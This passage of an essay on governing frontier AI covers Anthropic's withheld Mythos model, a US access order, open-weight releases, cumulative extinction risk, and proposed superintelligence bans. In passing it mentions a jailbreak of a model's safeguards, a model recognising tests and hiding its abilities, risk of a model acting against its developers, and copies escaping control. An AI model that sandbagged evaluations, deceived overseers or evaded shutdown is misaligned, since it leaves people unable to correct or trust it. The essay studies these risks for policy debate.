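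Companies also use their models to build more powerful ones. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reports OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 had scored 16.2 points higher than its predecessor on an index of how much a model can contribute to creating its successors. A rule that applied only from the day of public release would come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Most models are harmless, so requiring public permission for every training run would be excessive. Lawmakers would therefore have to set a level of ability above which internal use counts as a risk to the public.

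### Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so anyone who bought access might have used it to attack much of the world's software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations could then repair the flaws before criminals had a similar tool.

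Anthropic made this decision alone. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and dangers, relies mainly on the company's own tests but also includes results from outside groups, some of them government bodies. The company's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back, and no outside tester could stop a release. Anthropic also decided when its own staff could start using the model. It first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a review it had never held before. It then made an early version available to staff on February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

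Outsiders can complain if Anthropic breaks its own rules, but because those rules are voluntary, critics can only embarrass the company. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the company was late in publishing an assessment its policy required.

The evidence of the model's hacking ability was strong, because engineers could check each flaw it found. Anthropic was less sure about other dangers. It judged the risk that the model would act against its developers' intentions to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also admitted that late in testing it had found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do, and that its conclusions increasingly depended on subjective judgement. Häggström had warned the year before that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model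 will meet, and that a model that recognises a test may hide its abilities.

Simon Willison, a software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Like a research moratorium, it could also be reversed later. But it left Anthropic with an unusual power. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Claude Mythos*, notes that the company could in theory have used the flaws itself. Anthropic also chose who would get early protection. By mid-June it had discussed access with a handful of organisations in India but had not given it to any of them. Indians would benefit when Apple or Microsoft repaired its products, but Indian banks could not use the model to search their own systems.

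### The American order of June 12

In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, blocked dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked those blocks and went only to what Anthropic called trusted partners. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

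Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon's chief executive passed on a company researcher's warning about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which people already knew about and which other public models could find. If that is right, the order did little for safety. But the only detailed public account came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model.

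The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for its future models, and that officials kept the right to restrict access again. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which it did. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

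An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which risks its citizens should bear. But that claim is weaker if nobody can examine the government's reasons, and it does not extend to people in other countries. Customers and foreign governments had no chance to object before they lost access, and some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch". Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with a transparent and fair process.

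The secrecy around the June order also made it hard to rule out other motives. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the order. A court hearing or a published explanation would have helped people judge whether officials issued it to protect the public or to punish Anthropic for defying them.

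### Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro

The order worked because Anthropic had not released the model's weights. Reddie observes that export controls have so far not covered open-weight models, since nobody can contain a model once it is public. American officials can therefore block a hosted model, which its owner could also withdraw, but they have little control over the release of open weights, which nobody can reverse.

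Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights on November 4. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported that this cut the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the share of the improvement that Moonshot gave up was

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17

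or about a sixth. Removing knowledge is a sturdier safeguard than training a model to refuse, because people who have the weights must teach it what is missing instead of just undoing a restriction. But they can still do that, or let the model look up what it needs.

Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking ability was acceptable in its model. In the 12 days before it published the weights, outside researchers could have tested the model and asked the company to wait, but they could not have forced it to. The Chinese government could have intervened. It already requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, though mainly to control their output. People elsewhere had no say, though attackers might use the model against their computers.

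Both companies recognised the danger of AI that can hack, and both gave something up to reduce it. Anthropic could reconsider after seeing how its partners used Mythos Preview, a chance Moonshot did not have with Kimi. The companies used different tests, so the scores do not show whether Kimi was as capable as the model Anthropic withheld. If Kimi or a later open model is as capable, Anthropic will have gained time for repairs, but attackers will still have access to the ability. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the laboratory most willing to publish decides for the rest.

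### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights ask how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. If R₁ is the risk of a disaster when a company publishes a model and R₀ is the risk when it does not, the release is responsible only for the difference

R₁ − R₀

The added risk from releasing a model may be close to zero even when R₁ is large, because a criminal can use a different model, a textbook or a search engine. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers had not yet measured this added risk well enough for most kinds of misuse. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026 when it objected that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

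The argument is sound for any one release, but it can justify a long series of them. If 20 new models each add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, each company can truthfully say that it made almost no difference, but together they have added two percentage points. Measuring every model against the same baseline avoids this problem. In its tests for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic compares the help a model gives to what people could do with the tools of 2023, not to a rival's latest product.

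Open weights also allow outsiders to study a model without its maker's permission. They can look inside it for hidden behaviour, repeat one another's experiments on a version that never changes, and publish results that the company dislikes. If the model is available only as a service, customers see only its answers, and the company may change it at any time. But a company could provide many of the advantages of open weights by lending the weights to independent researchers before deciding whether to release them publicly. If the researchers found something alarming, the company could still hold the model back.

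The strongest case for open weights is about power. On June 12, Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to its best models because of a single letter. Nobody can cut off access this way for people who have their own copies of a model. Open weights also partly address Buterin's worry about rulers with obedient AI, because wide access gives ordinary people some means to defend themselves and to do without a supplier who mistreats them.

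But wide access also helps the few people who want to kill as many others as possible. If defenders can keep up with attackers, as they often can with software flaws, publishing a model may make everyone safer. If one attacker could cause irreparable harm, millions of people using the model responsibly would not make up for it. And if the model itself might escape control, more copies would give it more chances to do so, and no owner could switch them all off. The case for publishing is therefore good for models whose worst misuse society can survive, and much weaker for a model that could help someone build mirror bacteria.

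### The Faust parameter and accumulated risk

Small risks from many releases also add up when each company tries to stay below a fixed limit. Häggström explains why in an August 2025 paper, written just before OpenAI released GPT-5. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had even more reason to hold back GPT-5. Its benefits would be much greater than five saved minutes, but eight billion lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people at risk.

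Some risk is unavoidable, so people need a limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a person's Faust parameter, the highest probability of extinction that he or she would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%. With eight billion people alive, that means

0.02 × 8 × 10⁹ = 160 million expected deaths

and it is more than 6,000 times the three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly accepted for the atomic bomb. Aaronson's defence is that other things also threaten to destroy humanity, and AI might prevent them. Suppose that humanity would have a 5% chance of dying out without advanced AI, and that AI would cut the danger from other causes to 3%. A risk of about 2% from AI itself would then leave people no worse off. These figures are invented, but they show how a large risk could be reasonable for someone who expects AI to make the world much safer.

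Other people would accept very different levels of risk. *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a proposal to accept a one in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, or 800,000 expected deaths per model. A reader of Häggström's blog would accept a 1% chance and seriously consider 20%. Häggström replied that people should at least be asked for permission first. A person's Faust parameter describes the risk they would accept, but doesn't give them the right to impose that risk on anyone else.

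Many estimates of the danger are higher than Aaronson's limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers commonly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at 10% to 25% in 2023. Häggström does not state his own limit, but he thinks the present risk is well above it and that developers should have to prove otherwise before releasing a model.

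Aaronson meant his 2% to cover the continued development of AI as a whole. If Altman applied it to GPT-5 alone, he could apply it again to GPT-6, and other companies could do the same for their models. If each release independently had a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of 35 releases would do so is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

which makes extinction slightly more likely than survival. Häggström gives no exact number, but warns that this would happen after a few dozen releases.

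The sum assumes that the risks are independent, but they might have a common cause. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the industry's safety methods are useless, and that if they are, the first release will kill everyone. Surviving that release would show that the methods work, so the total risk from all 35 releases would still be 2%. However, more capable models could create new dangers, so surviving past releases may be little evidence that the next one is safe. If companies considered all the evidence so far and still found a new 2% risk before every release, the total would be 51% even if the models had much in common.

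Applying the limit to each release also means counting the same benefit more than once. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk because advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers, but 35 models cannot each remove the same danger. To keep the total risk from 35 independent releases below 2%, the average risk per release would have to be below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. No existing test can measure the risk of extinction that precisely.

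No company can by itself enforce a limit on the total risk from all companies' models. If five companies each kept the combined risk from their own models to 2%, and the risks were independent, they would expose everyone to a risk of almost 10%. Someone would have to divide a single risk allowance among them and refuse any release that exceeded it. This is a reason for public oversight even if every company is honest and careful.

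### Which rules can stop a release

No authority had that job in early December 2026. Several laws and agreements dealt with the most advanced models, but few of them gave anyone the power to stop a release:

| Check | Status | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| US review before release | Voluntary | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| US export controls | Used against Anthropic in June | Yes for a service, but not in practice for published weights |
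| California's law | In force | No |
| New York's law | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| European Union's AI Act | In force for these models | Not beforehand, but the EU can order a model off its market |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Started in autumn 2026 | No |

The American review comes from the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American drugs. The final order expressly avoids creating a compulsory licence. Ten days later, the administration used export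 controls to require a licence for Anthropic's models.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for review, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a deadly germ might not qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* reported in September that the detailed rules were still secret, and that neither companies nor officials had to publish the results or reveal who had taken part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. The developers most likely to publish open weights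 therefore have the least contact with the review.

The government also has few people to test models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) found that the centre responsible for this testing had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some observers hoped this would bring the centre more money, while critics feared politicians would soften its findings.

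On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. The companies later agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to aim for a review by independent board members by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

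Companies sometimes hold back their own models. The day before the accord, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra 6.1 because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). This is evidence that internal tests can change a company's decision, but another company with lower standards could have released a similar model.

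California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report on the risks of new models and notify the state of serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which most other rules do not cover. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules but cannot forbid a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it puts extinction in the same category as much smaller disasters.

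The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

Of these laws, the European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest power. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make them restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine them up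 to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop access to a model offered as a service, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already copied.

Outside evaluators can now see some models before the public does. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. They can publish their findings within an agreed scope, but they may have to remove confidential information, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. Unlike a government that receives a finished model 30 days before its release, these evaluators may notice a danger while only the company's staff are using the model. They can warn the company and the public, but they have no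 power to order the model switched off.

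## Who may decide whether superintelligence is built

Evaluators can estimate how dangerous an AI model is, but someone still has to decide whether the danger is worth accepting. With superintelligence, that decision would affect everyone on Earth. Before operating, a surgeon must explain the risks and get the patient's agreement, a rule called informed consent. Häggström considers whether this rule could apply to advanced AI and concludes that it would not work in its medical form.

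### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Häggström draws on a dilemma that Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, described for large engineering projects. If everyone a project might harm can veto it, no large project will go ahead, but without that veto, some of those people will face a danger they never accepted. Hansson thinks it is wrong to describe any arrangement weaker than an individual veto as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

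A veto for all eight billion people would block almost anything. Even if each person had only a one in a billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be

0.999999999⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

If any one person could veto a technology, railways and power grids would never have been built. Limiting the veto to technologies that might kill everyone would still let one person block such a technology when it would save everyone from some other disaster.

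Rather than leaving companies to do as they like, Häggström wants "democratically legitimate collective consent" from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw neither such elections nor voters who understood the risk.

### Majorities, affected people and fair exchange

People who lose a majority vote usually have a reason to accept the result, because they can try to reverse it at the next election. They could not reverse a decision that led to extinction or subjugation, so a bare majority has less authority to take that risk than to raise taxes. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo, and the same reasoning supports requiring a very large majority to build superintelligence. There is less reason to require a very large majority for a ban, because a later vote could lift it.

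Another approach starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle is hard to apply to most decisions. A change in American interest rates affects borrowers in Kenya, but few people think Kenyans should help choose the head of the American central bank. An existential risk avoids this difficulty because everyone has a vital interest in the outcome, so the principle gives all of humanity a say. It still leaves out future generations, who cannot vote even though their existence depends on the decision. It also leaves open whether having a say means voting directly, choosing representatives or only being able to object in public.

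Hansson's own answer is that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This explains why drivers do not need every pedestrian's consent. Pedestrians also travel in cars and buses, and an ambulance may one day save their lives, so they gain from a system in which people impose similar small risks on one another.

The builders of superintelligence do not yet offer the rest of the world a similar exchange. A farmer in Malawi would run the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in California, but would have no claim on the profits. Governments could agree to share the benefits, which would make the risk fairer but would not reduce it. They would also have to make the agreement enforceable, and people could not enforce it if they lost control to a superintelligence or to a company that owned one.

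### Whether one country's voters can accept the risk

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so American voters have more influence over them than anyone else. They and their families make up only about 4% of the world's population:

340 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.04

An American election could give a government the authority to accept a risk for Americans, but not for the other 96% of humanity, just as Cambridge could not consent to recombinant DNA research on behalf of Boston. Governments already impose deadly risks on foreigners by keeping nuclear weapons. Defenders of national decisions can cite this as a precedent, but it shows only that states have the power to impose such risks. Few people in countries without nuclear weapons would say they had agreed to the danger.

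A country has a much better claim to forbid superintelligence on its own territory than to allow it, because building it would endanger people abroad in a way that refusing would not. People abroad may miss out on new medicines if it is not built, but people do not normally have a right to inventions that nobody has made. A country's voters therefore do not need the world's permission to stop their own companies from building superintelligence, but they cannot accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

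### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

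Requiring both conditions separates the question of how large the danger is, which scientists are better placed to judge, from the question of who has the right to accept it. But the statement leaves open who would decide that the conditions had been met. It sets no figure for strong support and does not specify whether the public is one country's or the whole world's. These gaps may let the people who want to go ahead declare the conditions met themselves, as the flu researchers did in 2013.

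### What the polls asked

American polls give some idea of how far away public buy-in is. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five from 2026:

| Poll | People surveyed | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right? | 64% too fast |
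| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 59% too quickly |

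The wording probably affected the answers a great deal. In polls taken about a week apart, Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing down and CBS found 55%. The margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points, are too small to explain the 22-point gap. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for the halt and a condition for ending it, while the CBS question included neither. Many people may be willing to wait for a safety check but not to stop indefinitely.

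Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that reported results by party. In three of them, a majority of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. In the CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 68% of Democrats.

None of these questions mentioned superintelligence or extinction, or asked who should decide. A person could think that AI is developing too fast and still want someone to build superintelligence in 20 years. The answers are therefore poor evidence of support for a permanent ban, but they make it hard for companies to claim that Americans have agreed to the present pace. They don't show what people in other countries think.

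### How the Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

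The sponsors presented the bill as a way to take the decision away from companies. In his office's September 3 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that the American people "and people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future. The bill would not give people abroad a vote, but it would direct the American government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

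Its definition of superintelligence changed during the month. A first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader than the version they gave reporters on September 23, which appears in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Associated Press, which received the bill first, described it in a report that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In every version, a system counts as superintelligence if it passes either of two tests:

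| Source | Ability compared with humans | Power over humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, first summary | Can "match or exceed" humans in a broad range of domains or tasks, or is easy to modify so that it can | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government |
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, September 3 | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments |
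| Common Dreams, September 23 | "Exceeds" humans in most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Los Angeles Times, September 23 | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters because, under the first summary, a system merely as good as people at many tasks would have been illegal. A few experts think such systems already exist. The later version is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

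The test of power over humans matches the danger of extinction or subjugation more closely. A court applying it also wouldn't have to decide whether a machine is a new species or even intelligent. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, and by then the system would already exist.

### Whether the bill would ban existing AI

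To address this problem, the bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these characteristics and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive people, to break into computers and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

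Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw today's leading models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement that AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". They said this in their September 23 press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. People could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualification.

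The criticism is a sound reading of the bill. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it probably wouldn't affect a program that only reads X-rays. But most leading general-purpose models would be at risk of a ban, and a person who had downloaded one with open weights might be guilty of possessing it. The magazine also objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, though Casar called it a central target.

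Supporters could reply that some existing models are too dangerous, since several have broken into other organisations' computers. They would then have to defend a ban on products that people use every day. Alternatively, the bill could set measurable limits, such as how much faster a laboratory may work with the model than without it. Any limit high enough to allow today's models would give less warning of superintelligence.

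Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the bill was still in committee by late 2026. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republicans.

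The ban in the original bill has no expiry date and, unlike the one in the October 2025 statement, sets no conditions for lifting it. Congress could still repeal it if voters later changed their minds.

### The British bill

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on more such bans. The firm also quotes the argument that a "truly sovereign" Britain cannot allow anyone to develop such a threat to its security.

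Sovereignty is a good reason for Britain to forbid superintelligence at home. A ban could affect Google DeepMind, a major developer based in London, though Google could move the work abroad. But the ban would not protect British people from a superintelligence built in California or Beijing.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. So in November 2025 they published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Under it, people could keep using existing AI that was safe.

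The main limit would be on the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times as many as the treaty would allow. The limit is also a tenth of the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

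Inspectors could check compliance because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Governments would locate the existing chips and track new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

A limit on calculations would not be enough by itself, because better methods get more out of each calculation. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a legal training run would achieve as much as one 27 times its size does today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, with interviews and whistleblowers used to detect violations. Countries that refused to take part could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt their projects if necessary.

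Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the United States' lead, and that it would create some risk of authoritarian rule, the main objection to Bostrom's surveillance system. They argue that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. They also warn that progress could make the treaty less effective. They wanted to halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, and if Sanders and Casar are right about current models, that point has passed.

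At first only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's governing council, though it could admit others. Scher and colleagues think that a small council could respond faster and that it reflects which countries hold the most power. But the two countries have about 22% of the world's population, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government. The council could also raise the limits, so two governments might decide for everyone to end the halt. A treaty could address this by letting the council tighten the limits quickly but requiring many more countries to agree before relaxing them.

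### The companies' call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for AI's abilities to improve more slowly. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, having laboratories in democracies agree on safety standards, and coordinating with China where possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on the American government to back an international slowdown.

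The leaders proposed much less than a ban. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Amodei wrote that laboratories in democracies could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed. If Scher and colleagues are right about the size of that lead, the companies could delay for about six months. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. His science adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own.

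Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back better products, because customers lose and the companies may gain. The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown could protect the leading companies from smaller ones. But neither the leaders' public support for the same policy nor the lawsuit proves that they made an agreement.

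The suit does show why private restraint is hard to organise. Any company can legally slow down alone, as Sacks suggested, but it may lose customers to competitors. If companies agree to slow down together, they risk breaking competition law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

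A law that slowed every company equally would avoid both problems, and Amodei thinks regulating all the leading American companies is the most effective method. Such a law would also let people outside the industry decide when a slowdown was necessary. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each earlier promised to halt or delay work if their AI became too dangerous for their safeguards, but each company would judge for itself whether that had happened.

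### Landemore and Tang's citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compare the AI race to a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag and eat well for days, but only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take it. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing.

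Some invented numbers show how much trust a slowdown needs. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, that racing is worth 5, and that slowing down while anyone else races is worth nothing. With one rival, a company should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will do the same is above 50%. With four rivals who decide independently, it should slow down only if the chance p for each of them satisfies

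p⁴ × 10 > 5

which means that p must be above 84%. Anything that lets the companies see what the others are doing makes a slowdown more likely, even if nobody can force them to take part.

Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang think this assurance requires both inspections and a witness whom all sides can believe. Evaluators who are invited by a company and apply its own limits may not convince a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies are usually made up of ordinary people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations.

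Such an assembly would come closer to the all-affected principle than a national election or a council of two governments. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include about 42 Americans and 175 Chinese people. The assembly would not give every person a veto, so it would not meet Hansson's standard for informed consent. The organisers would have to protect members from pressure by their governments, and members would have to trust technical inspectors to tell them what the companies were doing.

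The comparison with a stag hunt assumes that everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning alone. If a government thinks winning alone is worth 15, it will race even if it is sure its rivals will slow down. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which suggests he sees the game this way. Assurance that rivals will slow down would not change the mind of a leader who considers the danger small, but an assembly might do so indirectly by persuading voters.

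An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises researchers on AI and democracy for concentrating on temporary assemblies of this kind. It recommends paying more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This matters because an assembly disbands after it reports, and companies could then ignore its conclusions unless parties, unions or campaigners took them up. The Cambridge review board of 1976 had an elected council to turn its recommendations into law, but a global assembly would have no world legislature to do the same.

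AI companies could also ask the public directly through their chatbots. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes Landemore's observation that no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with as many people as the leading chatbots, which each have around a billion monthly users. Surveying these users would be a cheap way to hear from people in many countries. But chatbot users are not representative of humanity, and the companies would choose the questions in a survey about their own future.

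### The lives that a delay might cost

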